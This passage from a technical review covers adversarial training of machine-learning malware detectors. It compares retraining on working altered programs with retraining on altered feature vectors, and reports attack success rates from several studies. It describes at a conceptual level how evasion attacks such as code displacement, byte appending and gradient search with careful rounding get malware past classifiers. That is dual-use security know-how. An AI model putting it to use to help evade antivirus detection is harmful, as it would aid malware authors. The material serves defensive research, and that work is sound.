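The evasion rates include malware that the network missed even without an attack. The rFGSM-trained network missed 5.7% without an attack, so rFGSM added only 0.2 percentage points. Grosse's attack, which was not used in its training, evaded it 35% of the time.

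Each network looks robust if the defender tests it only with the attack used in its training. The network trained with BCA let through 7.9% of files under BCA but 99.5% under either form of FGSM.

BCA was also a weak attack on the ordinary network. This may be because its published formula picks the feature with the largest derivative, even if the program already has that feature. The add-only rule then reverses the flip, and the next step picks the same feature again. This would happen in the worked example, where feature 1 has the largest weight. BGA would fail there too, because features 1 and 2 make the gradient's norm so large that the cut-off is 0.39, while the best permitted addition has a derivative of only 0.25. Both attacks would return the file unchanged, although two additions are enough to evade the classifier.

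Al-Dujaili and colleagues also counted how many distinct malicious vectors each network was trained on, relative to ordinary training. The ratio was 4.0 for rFGSM and 1.0 for BCA, which fits the idea that BCA often got stuck. They propose tracking this ratio during training as an indicator of robustness. It is a rough indicator, because dFGSM had a higher ratio than Grosse's method (2.6 versus 1.6), but its network did much worse when each faced the attack that worked best against it (99.2% versus 69.3%).

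The rFGSM-trained network also had a higher FPR than the ordinary network (11.8% compared with 8.2%), so some of its lower evasion rate may come from flagging more files of every kind. Both rates are around a hundred times what a vendor could accept. The researchers altered only vectors, so they did not test whether training on real files would be practical.

### Adversarial training with altered programs

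In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) started with a MalConv network already trained on 278,316 Windows files. It detected 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They continued its training in batches of four unaltered and four adversarial files, and gave the two kinds equal weight in the loss.

Lucas and colleagues used three white-box attacks. In-place replacement (IPR) exchanges instructions for equivalent ones. Displacement (Disp) moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The Kreuk attack, named after its first author, appends bytes to the end of the file. IPR and Disp use the gradient to decide which changes to keep, while Kreuk uses it to choose the bytes. Disp and Kreuk may increase the file size by at most 1%, 3% or 5%. Lucas and colleagues assume that the altered programs behave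 as before, but do not test this.

Computing time was the main obstacle. A full-strength IPR attack made up to 200 passes over a program and took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One epoch, in which the model trains on the whole dataset once, needed 55,000 batches with four adversarial samples each. Producing these at full strength would have taken about 31 years on one machine. The researchers limited the training attacks to one to ten passes, made the code up to 16 times faster and ran more than 140 attacks in parallel on 13 servers. An epoch then took one to ten days.

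Samples from the weaker attacks were good enough for training. The full 200-pass Disp attack evaded the original model 90% of the time, averaged over the three budgets. Its success rate fell to 30% after training on one-pass Disp samples and to 9% after training on ten-pass samples. Training on files that had grown by 1% also protected against attacks that grew files by 5% about as well as training on all three sizes.

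The study also shows more clearly than MDEA whether samples need guidance. Training on random Disp changes lowered the attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while training on gradient-guided changes with the same number of passes lowered it to 13%. For Kreuk, random bytes lowered it from 84% to 79%, and guided bytes lowered it to 30%. Random IPR changes had no effect. Lucas and colleagues also report how fresh attacks performed against each retrained model, which the MDEA study did not.

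In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) credit this work with reducing attack success from 90% to 5%. The figure is accurate, but it applies only to Disp and to the best of the many models, which was trained for a full epoch on ten-pass Disp samples with all three budgets. Lucas and colleagues give 9% for ten-pass training elsewhere in their paper, which may be an average over several stages of training. For the other attacks, the best results also came from training on the same attack, which reduced success from 26% to 6% for IPR and from 84% to 30% for Kreuk. All these rates come from the same 100 malicious files, so a measured 5% is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%.

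Other attacks still worked well on these models. In a 2024 follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues list the full results for the most robust model from each kind of training. The table shows attack success in percent for the 1%, 3% and 5% budgets, in that order, and the TPR on unaltered malware at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Training | IPR | Disp | Kreuk | TPR |
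|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 78 / 94 / 99 | 65 / 90 / 95 | 96 |
| IPR | 7 | 57 / 77 / 88 | 70 / 93 / 94 | 96 |
| Disp | 13 | 5 / 8 / 11 | 36 / 55 / 71 | 93 |
| Kreuk | 19 | 50 / 66 / 80 | 19 / 37 / 50 | 87 |
| All three | 13 | 10 / 12 / 21 | 9 / 21 / 33 | 91 |

An attacker who can choose the method would use Kreuk against the Disp-trained model and succeed 71% of the time. IPR training hardly helps against such an attacker, since Kreuk still succeeds 94% of the time. Training on all three attacks lowers the highest success rate to 33%, but also lowers the TPR from 96% to 91%.

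Lucas, Pai and colleagues also tested their combined model on files altered by MAB-Malware, a generator not used in its training. The combined model let through about 51% of the altered files, compared with 77% for the original model. Some protection therefore carries over to unfamiliar changes. Most of MAB-Malware's changes occasionally produce invalid files, so both percentages may be too high.

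Training on stronger samples can also make the model worse. When the researchers trained on Kreuk samples of all three sizes, the TPR fell from 96% to 17%. The Kreuk attack's success rate rose to 94%, because it had become very easy to score below the threshold that kept the FPR at 0.1%.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi say that the training takes 8 to 12 times as long as ordinary training, but Lucas and colleagues do not report this figure. The follow-up gives estimates of 12 to 463 days of processor time per model, and 174 days for the model trained on all three attacks. Its own method, GreedyBlock, took about 11 days and had a better result. The most successful attack evaded the best model only 17% of the time, and the TPR was still 96%. GreedyBlock saves time by training on altered byte sequences that need not run as programs. The 17% is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers chose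 that model from 375 candidates using the same attacks and 100 files that produced this figure.

### Testing a finished model for the worst case

A defender who tests a model only with black-box access is relying on attackers not knowing how it works. Attackers could find out at any time, since they can copy and analyze a classifier that runs on customers' computers. White-box testing also explores more possible attacks for the same effort. When a black-box test finds no evasive sample, the search may only have run out of queries.

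Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) show how much the attacker's knowledge can matter in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. They tested eight neural networks that detect Android malware, using 10,000 yes-or-no features per app. One of them, PAD-SMA, combines an adversarially trained classifier with a second network that checks for tampering. An attack on PAD-SMA succeeded 3.32% of the time when it ignored the second network and 94.56% of the time when it took both networks into account.

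But white-box access alone does not make an attack strong. An earlier evaluation tested PAD-SMA with 15 gradient-based attacks, and none succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi point to two common faults in such tests: they run attacks with too few steps and the same settings for every model, and they use crude rounding.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured the effect of rounding separately. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest fractional change that evades a model, so rounding can easily undo it, as in the worked example. With the better of the two customary rounding methods, the attack succeeded on 49.45% of files against an undefended network and 8.25% against PAD-SMA. They then sorted the features by the size of their fractional change and switched them one at a time, checking the model after each switch.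 This change alone raised the success rate to 100% and 36.82%, respectively. In the worked example, this kind of rounding would succeed at the second feature.

Their own attack, σ-binary, includes this rounding in its search. It minimises the loss for the label "benign" together with a smooth approximation of the number of changed features, in which a feature with change δᵢ contributes δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ). This term is 0 for an unchanged feature and, when σ is small, close to 1 for any sizeable change. The attack also varies how far past the decision boundary it aims, since rounding may move a point just beyond the boundary back across it. The table gives the attack's success rate with at most 10 changed features, at most 50, and no limit, along with each model's FPR.

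| Model | 10 changes | 50 changes | No limit | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| Four models with a tampering detector but no adversarial training | 91–97% | 100% | 100% | 4.28–10.63% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

None of the eight models withstood an attack that could make unlimited changes. The four that rely on a tampering detector alone did no better than the undefended network, and half of the successful attacks on them needed four changes or fewer. Only the three adversarially trained models were meaningfully harder to evade. AT-MaxMA, trained on a mixture of attacks, was the most robust when few changes were allowed, and the median successful attack on it changed 30 features. AT-rFGSM uses the training method that did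 best in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' experiment, where the attack used in training had hardly any effect on the trained network. Here a stronger attack evaded AT-rFGSM more than half the time with ten changes.

The resistant models also flag two to three times as many benign apps as the undefended network, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not set all models to the same FPR. A stricter threshold can't explain all of their resistance, because one of the models with only a tampering detector has the highest FPR, 10.63%, and σ-binary still evaded it 94.75% of the time with ten changes.

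AT-MaxMA also shows that testing with a single gradient attack can mislead. One version of PGD succeeded against it only 32.76% of the time, while σ-binary succeeded 96.62% of the time. A defender who ran only that version of PGD would have concluded that AT-MaxMA stopped two attacks in three. Mimicry, which uses no gradients and makes malware resemble benign samples, succeeded 83.09% of the time, so an attack with full knowledge of the model is not always the worst case.

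A defence can also make gradients uninformative without removing the model's weaknesses, a problem known as gradient masking. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's own defence reduces the precision of feature values when the model is uncertain. They suggest that it does well against the Carlini–Wagner attack because the reduced precision disrupts the gradients. They took precautions against masking, such as passing gradients through the rounding step and using attacks adapted to the defence, but every attack in their test relies on gradients. A genetic search, which needs only the model's scores, would be a useful independent check.

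Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered feature vectors without building apps from them. Some of their successful vectors may not correspond to any working app, so real attackers could find these models harder to evade than the table suggests.

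## Choosing between working programs and altered feature vectors

Some of the attacks described so far, such as EvadeML and GAMMA, produce real files, while others, such as σ-binary, only change vectors. A defender who retrains has to decide which kind to add to the training data. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared the time each takes in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For a Windows malware classifier, a gradient attack altered a vector in 0.002 seconds, while a genetic search that built and tested files took 45.3 seconds per sample. At those rates, 1,500 vectors take 3 seconds and 1,500 working files take about 19 hours.

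Altered feature vectors, which take little compute to produce, can be useful even if they match no possible program. In the five-feature example from the first section, a program that calls the function G (feature 4, weight −0.25) must also load the library L (feature 5). Suppose loading L adds only 0.05 to the score instead of 0.20. The impossible vector (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), which has G without L, then scores 0.70, and the working program (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) scores 0.75, both below the threshold of 0.80.

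The defender labels the impossible vector malicious and retrains. Retraining a linear model changes only its weights. If the weight of feature 4 shrinks to −0.10, the impossible vector scores 0.85 and the working program 0.90, so the classifier catches both. A decision tree could instead learn the rule that G without L is malicious. This rule fits the training sample but never applies to a real file, so the tree still misses the working program.

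### Four conditions for a realizable attack

Pierazzi and colleagues turn the four requirements listed in the first section into formal conditions on a sequence of changes T that an attack applies to a file z:

- **Available transformations.** T contains only changes from a set 𝒯 that the attacker can make automatically.
- **Preserved semantics.** The files z and T(z) give the same result in every test of a chosen test suite Υ.
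- **Plausibility.** T(z) passes a set of checks Π, usually manual, of whether it looks like a genuine program.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up step A in a set Λ.

These conditions describe an attacker's task, and a defender who only wants training data can relax some of them. Preserved semantics matters most, because it determines whether the label "malicious" is correct. The available transformations should cover whatever real attackers can do. The importance of robustness to preprocessing depends on the defender's product. If the product strips unused code before scoring, samples that rely on such code add little. Plausibility matters less for a classifier that works without human review, since an attacker can fool it with a file that an analyst would find implausible.

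The conditions a file must meet also limit its feature vector, and a defender can write some of these limits down, such as "feature 4 requires feature 5". As a compromise, the defender can search among vectors but accept only those that obey the known limits. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if valid changes to the file can produce every permitted change to the vector, finding an evasive vector guarantees that an evasive file exists. This condition rarely holds for all of a program's features, but it may hold for some, and a search restricted to those produces only realizable samples.

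### Checking that a program still works

*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* distinguishes three levels of validity: the altered file keeps a valid format, it still runs, and it still does what the original malware did. A defender needs the third level and usually checks it by running both versions in the same sandbox and comparing what they do.

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten attacks on Android classifiers and found that most relied on smoke tests, which check whether an app installs and starts. Some studies also looked for particular log messages or sent random taps to the app. These tests can miss a loss of function, because malicious code often runs in the background without any visible effect. *DroidBreaker* instead compares the original and altered apps' logs and the system functions they call.

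Scano and colleagues also rate the share of functional apps as low for Pierazzi and colleagues' own attack, which transplants code from benign apps. The transplanted code never runs, so in theory it cannot disturb the malware, but it brings in many dependencies, and the resulting app often fails to build or work. Scano and colleagues present a competing attack, so they have an interest in this comparison. Still, their finding is a reason to test whether the modified apps work, even when an attack is designed to preserve their function.

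Comparing the behaviour of original and altered malware is difficult because, as with EvadeML's PDFs, behaviour can vary between runs. *Tarallo* (2025), an attack on classifiers that analyse runtime behaviour, therefore includes five sandbox runs of the original and altered malware. Malware may also detect the sandbox and stop. For this reason, *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) tested each class of change in advance on benign programs, which should not hide their behaviour. This also takes less work than testing every sample, which *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) calls inefficient and unrealistic. But a change that is safe for the tested programs may break an unusual one, and two safe changes may conflict when combined.

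A check can wrongly accept broken malware or wrongly reject working malware, and these errors affect the training set differently. Suppose a search produces 1,000 evasive files that all start, but 300 no longer do any harm. If the check accepts every file that starts, 30% of the new batch will be harmless files labelled malicious, which could increase false alarms. The attack success rate would also be too high, because it would count those 300 files as successes.

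A check that is too strict discards working malware, and the remaining samples may be unrepresentative. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) compares behaviour reports from the scanning service VirusTotal before and after each alteration. It excludes more than 90% of its original dataset as non-functional and keeps 6,037 samples.

### AutoRobust and the case for realizable changes

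In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue that a defender should train only on changes that attackers can make. A gradient step usually produces a feature vector that no program has. The nearest realizable vector may lie in a different direction and may not evade the classifier, so training on gradient samples can cover regions that no attacker can reach. A search that applies only valid changes produces only realizable samples.

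A theorem relates a classifier's robustness to the reward earned by an agent that changes a sample step by step. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the sample evades the classifier and 0 if it does not. The classifier is "p-robust" to a set of permitted changes if the best possible agent earns an average reward of 1 − p. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the average reward is the attack success rate. In practice, nobody knows whether a trained agent is the best possible one, so a better agent might succeed even if the trained one fails every time. The theorem also does not cover changes outside the permitted set.

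AutoRobust hardens a neural network used in a commercial antivirus product. The network classifies reports of what a program did in a sandbox. Each report has 13 categories of entries, such as the files the program opened and the commands it executed. The dataset contains 8,600 benign programs and 17,600 malicious ones from three families, all run without network access. An agent edits the reports, using reinforcement learning to learn from rewards which actions to take. At each step, it chooses the kind of edit, the category and the text. It can add entries to any category and replace them in any category except the list of system functions, but it can't remove any. If it renames a file, it makes the same change throughout the report.

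In each of 15 rounds, the agent attacked the classifier and the defender added the resulting reports to the training data. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then trained a new agent from scratch and used it to attack the final classifier on held-out samples. The table gives the new agent's success rate with limits of 1,000 and 2,000 edits. Both limits are high, since an average report has about 1,000 entries.

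| Task | Training | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Which family | Ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

Training a new agent makes this a much better test than measuring accuracy on leftover training samples. But the new agent chooses from the same list of edits as the agent that produced the training data, so AutoRobust had trained against this type of attack and the gradient-trained model had not. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested neither model against a genetic search or any other outside attack. They also report accuracy rather than detection at a fixed FPR, so it is unclear whether the hardened model would raise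 more false alarms at a vendor's threshold.

AutoRobust edits the reports directly instead of building working files, although the paper's title refers to the problem space. Running every altered program for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. By modifying the sandbox's monitoring component, the researchers confirmed on a handful of programs that real software could produce such edits. AutoRobust is therefore evidence for using feature vectors that obey realistic limits, and it suggests that a defender can gain much of the benefit of working files without building them.

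### Retraining PDF classifiers on files and on vectors

Tong, Li and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, compared the two kinds of sample directly. They used four PDF classifiers, all support vector machines, which separate malicious from benign files with a boundary in feature space. SL2013 uses 6,087 yes-or-no features, and its successor Hidost uses 961. Each feature records whether a document contains a particular structural path, which is a chain of references from one object to another. The other two classifiers are versions of PDFRate with 135 features that describe metadata and content. PDFRate-R uses numerical values, and PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

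For the realizable version, Tong and colleagues attacked each classifier with EvadeML, the genetic search that tests every PDF in a sandbox. They started from 40 malicious files, added the evasive variants to the training data, retrained and repeated this for up to ten rounds. For the feature-space version, they searched for the vector x that minimises

Q(x) = f(x) + λ · ‖x − x_M‖²,

where f is the classifier's score, x_M is the original malicious vector and λ sets the price of change. The search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, then restarts from other points. It has no rule about which vectors correspond to working PDFs.

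They then ran EvadeML afresh against each retrained classifier, starting from 100 other malicious files. The table gives its success rate.

| Classifier | Original | Retrained on EvadeML files | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on vectors with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 84% | 4% | 38% | 13% |
| Hidost | 98% | 2% | 30% | 0% |
| PDFRate-R | 98% | 4% | 0% | not applicable |
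| PDFRate-B | 0% | not needed | 0% | 0% |

Retraining on working files protected the two structural classifiers far better than retraining on unrestricted feature vectors, but the vectors did at least as well for PDFRate-R. However, retraining on the vectors lowered detection on ordinary files at low FPRs, with clear drops for Hidost below 1% and PDFRate-R below 1.5%, a range that includes the FPRs vendors use. Retraining on EvadeML's working files left performance on ordinary files almost unchanged. Discarding the numerical values made PDFRate-B immune to EvadeML without any retraining.

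The last column adds a constraint based on conserved features, which Tong and colleagues define as features that destroy the malicious behaviour if changed alone. To find them, they deleted each object in a malicious PDF and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they also tried replacing the object with one from a benign file. They counted a feature as conserved for that file if both changes stopped the behaviour. Results differed between files, so they dropped a feature from the combined list if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in.

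This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Many concern embedded JavaScript, which the malicious code often uses. Tong and colleagues repeated the feature-space retraining but did not let the search change these features. With only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features fixed, EvadeML's success rate against it fell from 38% to 13%, and the classifier regained much of the performance it had lost on ordinary files.

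Ordinary statistics would not have found these features. A linear model trained to select the eight most useful features chose only three of the conserved ones. A feature can separate malware from benign files well just because attackers have not tried to change it. Expert judgement was also unreliable. Fixing only the features related to JavaScript reduced EvadeML's success rate to 0% against SL2013 but only to 47% against Hidost.

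Conserved features alone don't make a good classifier. A version of SL2013 that used only these eight withstood EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 4%. A version of PDFRate-B that used only its conserved features failed every time against a custom attack that exploited a flaw in how PDFRate extracts features. The full PDFRate-B, retrained with its conserved features held fixed, let through only 2% of the files from that attack.

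Tong and colleagues then tried attacks that had not been used in the retraining, and the ranking reversed. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, succeeded every time against most of the classifiers hardened with EvadeML but never against those retrained on vectors with conserved features. Inserting malicious code into benign PDFs also defeated most of the EvadeML-hardened classifiers. Training on working files from one generator had therefore protected these classifiers mainly against that generator.

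The comparison is somewhat biased towards retraining on altered feature vectors. MalGAN alters vectors and produces no PDFs, so it resembles the feature-space attack used in retraining. EvadeML also started from only 40 files, while the feature-space search apparently started from all of the malicious files in the training data, about 5,600. More varied starting files might have made the EvadeML-trained classifiers less specialised.

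### The same question in three domains

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic samples protects against realistic attacks in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words by swapping characters, while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. For botnets, the unrealistic attack is PGD, the standard gradient method, and the realistic one, FENCE, uses gradients but preserves the relationships between network features. For malware, the realistic attack is AIMED, a genetic search that alters Windows files and checks them in a sandbox. The table gives each model's accuracy under the realistic attack.

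| Domain and dataset | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic samples | Hardened with realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text, Tweet Offensive | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text, AG News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

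In the malware experiment, the researchers retrained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, with samples made from 1,500 malicious files. AIMED samples raised accuracy under attack by 19 percentage points and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary files. Samples from PGD and from MoEvA2, a genetic search among vectors, had almost no effect. MoEvA2 samples left accuracy at 75.8% when the search respected known limits on the features and 75.4% when it did not. Using 6,000 unrealistic samples instead of 1,500 didn't help either.

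Unrestricted samples worked perfectly for botnets, but not all of the botnet classifiers were good. The Rbot model ranked a botnet connection above a normal one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the two kinds of sample had moved from the originals. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. They also measured aggressiveness, which is the distance a sample had moved divided by the distance from its original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class.

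The average cosine similarity was about 0.9 for text and between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, but only 0.39 for malware. AIMED's changes had an average aggressiveness of 42, compared with about 0.02 for the unrealistic malware samples. In the botnet data, PGD could substitute for FENCE because both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port.

The malware samples had much less in common. MoEvA2 changed almost only the features that describe byte frequencies. AIMED changed those too, but also changed many that describe imported functions, and 266 features changed in every AIMED sample. All of MoEvA2's samples satisfied the researchers' written limits, yet retraining on them did not help. Satisfying the limits is therefore not enough if the search explores only a small part of what they allow.

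### Why the results differ

Retraining on feature vectors altered without any realism constraint made PDFRate-R fully resistant to EvadeML, but did not help Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware classifier or the antivirus component that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested. The features account for part of the difference. Tong and colleagues used the same type of classifier, the same PDFs and the same attack throughout, but found that this retraining worked much better for PDFRate-R than for SL2013 or Hidost.

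The evidence on the classifier's effect is weaker, because none of the three studies changed the classifier while keeping the features and attack the same. A random forest could isolate impossible vectors with special rules, as the tree in the example does, and that might explain why Dyrmishi and colleagues saw no benefit. But the antivirus component is a neural network, and gradient-based samples hardly helped it either, so decision trees can't be the whole explanation.

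The strength of the attacks probably matters at least as much. Tong and colleagues' feature-space search attacked the classifier itself, pushed its score as low as possible and started again after each retraining. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained only once, using PGD samples generated against a separate neural network because a random forest has no usable gradient. Those samples barely differed from the originals. The experiment compared weak vectors with strong files, so it can't show how strong vectors would have performed.

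Lucas, Lin and colleagues obtained their most robust model by training on byte sequences altered by GreedyBlock, which also suggests that training samples need not be working programs. Bostani and colleagues similarly conclude that realizable samples help preserve clean performance but improve robustness only under certain conditions.

A defender can find out fairly quickly whether altered feature vectors are adequate for a particular classifier by comparing them with working files. At 45 seconds each, 200 files take about two and a half hours to generate. If the files and vectors change the same features, in roughly the same direction and by roughly the same amount, retraining on vectors has a good chance of protecting against the attack that produced the files. If they don't, Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest learning new limits from the working files, or steering the vector search towards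 them, rather than generating more of the same vectors.

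## Retraining with the right number and strength of samples

A defender with a batch of adversarial samples must still decide whether to retrain the model from scratch, how many rounds to run, how many adversarial samples to mix with the ordinary data, and how heavily altered those samples may be. Poor choices can cause more false alarms, weaken detection of ordinary malware, or leave the model protected against only one attack.

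### Starting afresh or fine-tuning

Retraining from scratch discards the old parameters and trains a new model on the ordinary data and the adversarial samples together. Fine-tuning continues training from the old parameters. It usually takes much less computation, but the model can lose abilities that the new training data doesn't cover. Fine-tuning suits neural networks, but defenders normally rebuild a tree ensemble because it has no weights to adjust gradually.

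*Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection* (2022) gives an example from a related task, locating functions in compiled programs. The researchers fine-tuned a neural network on programs altered to mislead it. Its score on altered programs rose from 0.198 to 0.938, but its score on ordinary programs fell from 0.924 to 0.810.

Mixing in ordinary data limits this damage. Lucas and colleagues fine-tuned MalConv on batches in which half the files were unaltered, but the model still got worse at first. The table gives the share of ordinary malware it detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which was 96% before fine-tuning.

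| Attack used in training | After 10,000 batches | After 25,000 | After 55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 92.4% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Disp | 89.8% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Kreuk (files grow by 1%) | 84.4% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| All three | 83.8% | 89.1% | 91.2% |

Robustness levelled off before detection of ordinary malware did. Training on Disp samples cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 21% in the first 10,000 batches, but the next 45,000 lowered it only to 14%. A defender who stopped training once robustness levelled off would release a model that misses five percentage points more ordinary malware than it would with further training.

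Lucas and colleagues reset each model's threshold to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, so the damage appears here as missed malware. With the old threshold, it could have appeared as false alarms instead.

Defenders who lack the original training data can do less fine-tuning. *PhantomCall* (2026), which presents an attack that alters a program's graph of function calls, fine-tuned classifiers without their original data. It kept the fine-tuning set small because a larger one, drawn from a different source, could have made the models worse. It then reset the thresholds using separate benign files, between 1,683 and 7,886 per classifier. A vendor would need more files than that. At an FPR of 0.1%, 1,683 files allow only one or two false alarms, so one or two unusual programs would determine the threshold.

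### One batch or repeated rounds

A single batch of adversarial samples covers only the weaknesses the search found in the old model. After fine-tuning the function-detection network, the researchers searched for new alterations and degraded its performance again with little effort.

Repeated rounds address this but can cause forgetting. Suppose a linear classifier flags files that score above 0.80, and a malicious file scores 1.00. Adding harmless feature A or B lowers the score by 0.25, so either one is enough to evade detection. In round 1, the search finds A, and retraining changes A's weight from −0.25 to −0.05. The altered file now scores 0.95, so the classifier flags it.

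In round 2 the search finds B. The defender fine-tunes on ordinary data and the new B samples, without the A samples. The weight of B shrinks, but A is still common in benign files and no longer appears in the training malware, so its weight drifts back to −0.25. The file from round 1 scores 0.75 and passes as benign again.

Bostani and colleagues expect linear classifiers to be especially prone to forgetting because they have little capacity to fit both old and new samples. A defender can reduce the risk by including samples from every round in the training set. To detect forgetting, the defender can keep some samples from each round out of training and test every new version of the model on them.

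The number of original programs matters as well as the number of altered samples. Lucas and colleagues prepared 126,009 programs for alteration, whereas earlier work with the same attacks had used 200. They warn that a network trained on many versions of a few programs could memorise the bytes that the attacks never change, and so recognise every altered version of those programs without learning to resist the alterations. A defender can check for this by testing on altered versions of programs that were not used in training.

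### The share of adversarial samples

Adding too many adversarial samples can cause false alarms. Suppose 100 benign files in the training set look the same to the classifier as the adversarial samples. With 25 adversarial samples, 20% of this group is malicious, so a classifier whose scores match the proportions gives each file a score of 0.20. With 900 adversarial samples, the score rises to 0.90, above a threshold of 0.80, so the classifier catches the adversarial samples but also flags all 100 benign files. On customers' computers, where such benign files are far more common than adversarial ones, most of these alerts would be false. Al-Dujaili and colleagues explain the higher FPR of their adversarially trained networks in much the same way.

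Papers measure the share of adversarial samples differently. Lucas and colleagues made half of all the files in a batch adversarial, while Bostani and colleagues count adversarial samples as a share of the malware only. About a tenth of Bostani and colleagues' apps are malicious, so if the batches keep that mix, an adversarial share of 50% is about 5% of the training data. A defender who copied "50%" from one set-up to the other could use about ten times too many or too few adversarial samples.

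Adding adversarial samples also raises the proportion of malware in the training data, which itself affects error rates and the attack success rate. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* reports results for a network trained with different proportions of ordinary malware and no adversarial samples. Raising the proportion from 10% to 50% cut the share of malware missed from 17% to 6%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. The attack success rate fell from 78% to 63% at a proportion of 30%, then rose to 69% at 50%.

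Some of the apparent benefit of adversarial samples may come from training on more malware. A defender can check this by training a second model with the same number of ordinary malware files in place of the adversarial samples. This test complements MDEA's control, which used randomly altered malware.

In their follow-up, Lucas and colleagues altered a smaller share of the files in each training batch. The older Greedy method altered half of each batch, and its most robust model detected 76% of ordinary malware. The best model trained with the newer GreedyBlock method detected 96%, with one altered file per batch. But GreedyBlock also grouped the altered bytes into blocks, switched off random parts of the network during training, and allowed smaller budgets and longer training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from altering fewer files.

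### The perturbation budget and the strength of the attack

If the training budget is too small, the model may have no protection against an attacker who makes larger changes. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), for example, reports that robustness did not extend beyond the trained budget. If the budget is too large, training includes samples that the classifier can hardly tell from benign files.

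*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows both problems in Magika, Google's classifier for identifying file types. The researchers trained a private version on samples made against the public one. The private version resisted attacks that changed about five bytes, but attacks that changed more still got through. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training samples had up to 10 bytes changed, and below 90% with up to 15. The researchers did not pursue the defence further, partly because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users.

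On Windows programs, training with a small budget sometimes protects against larger changes, as Lucas and colleagues found for Disp. With Greedy training, however, a 1% budget made all three of their attacks less successful, but a 3% or 5% budget made them more successful and greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary files. A defender can start with a small budget if it also tests the model with attacks that exceed that budget.

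More effort per sample also helps, with diminishing returns. Training on samples from three passes of Disp, which took 45 seconds per file, lowered the full attack's success rate to 16%. With ten passes, which took 101 seconds per file, the rate fell to 9%.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *LSGAN-AT*, consider sample quality a key factor in a model's robustness. They trained a neural network to generate adversarial vectors of system calls. A detector trained on these vectors recognised more than 65% of adversarial samples and outperformed one trained on samples from the older generator MalGAN. Other experiments suggest that samples that fool the model more convincingly are not always better for training.

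### The Rubik experiments

The studies above mostly vary one setting for one kind of model. Bostani and colleagues built a framework called Rubik to study how the settings interact. They trained more than 1,000 Android classifiers and ran more than 3,000 evaluations, which took over six months. Testing every combination of their settings would have required nearly 27,000 models.

The researchers used two datasets. DREBIN20 has about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, and APIGraph has about 323,000 from 2012 to 2018. They described each app with one of two sets of yes-or-no features. The DREBIN feature set is large and sparse, meaning each app has only a few of the features. The researchers kept the 10,000 most distinctive of its original 1.5 million features. The RAMDA feature set is small and dense, with 379 features. For each feature set, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM),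 a decision tree and a deep neural network.

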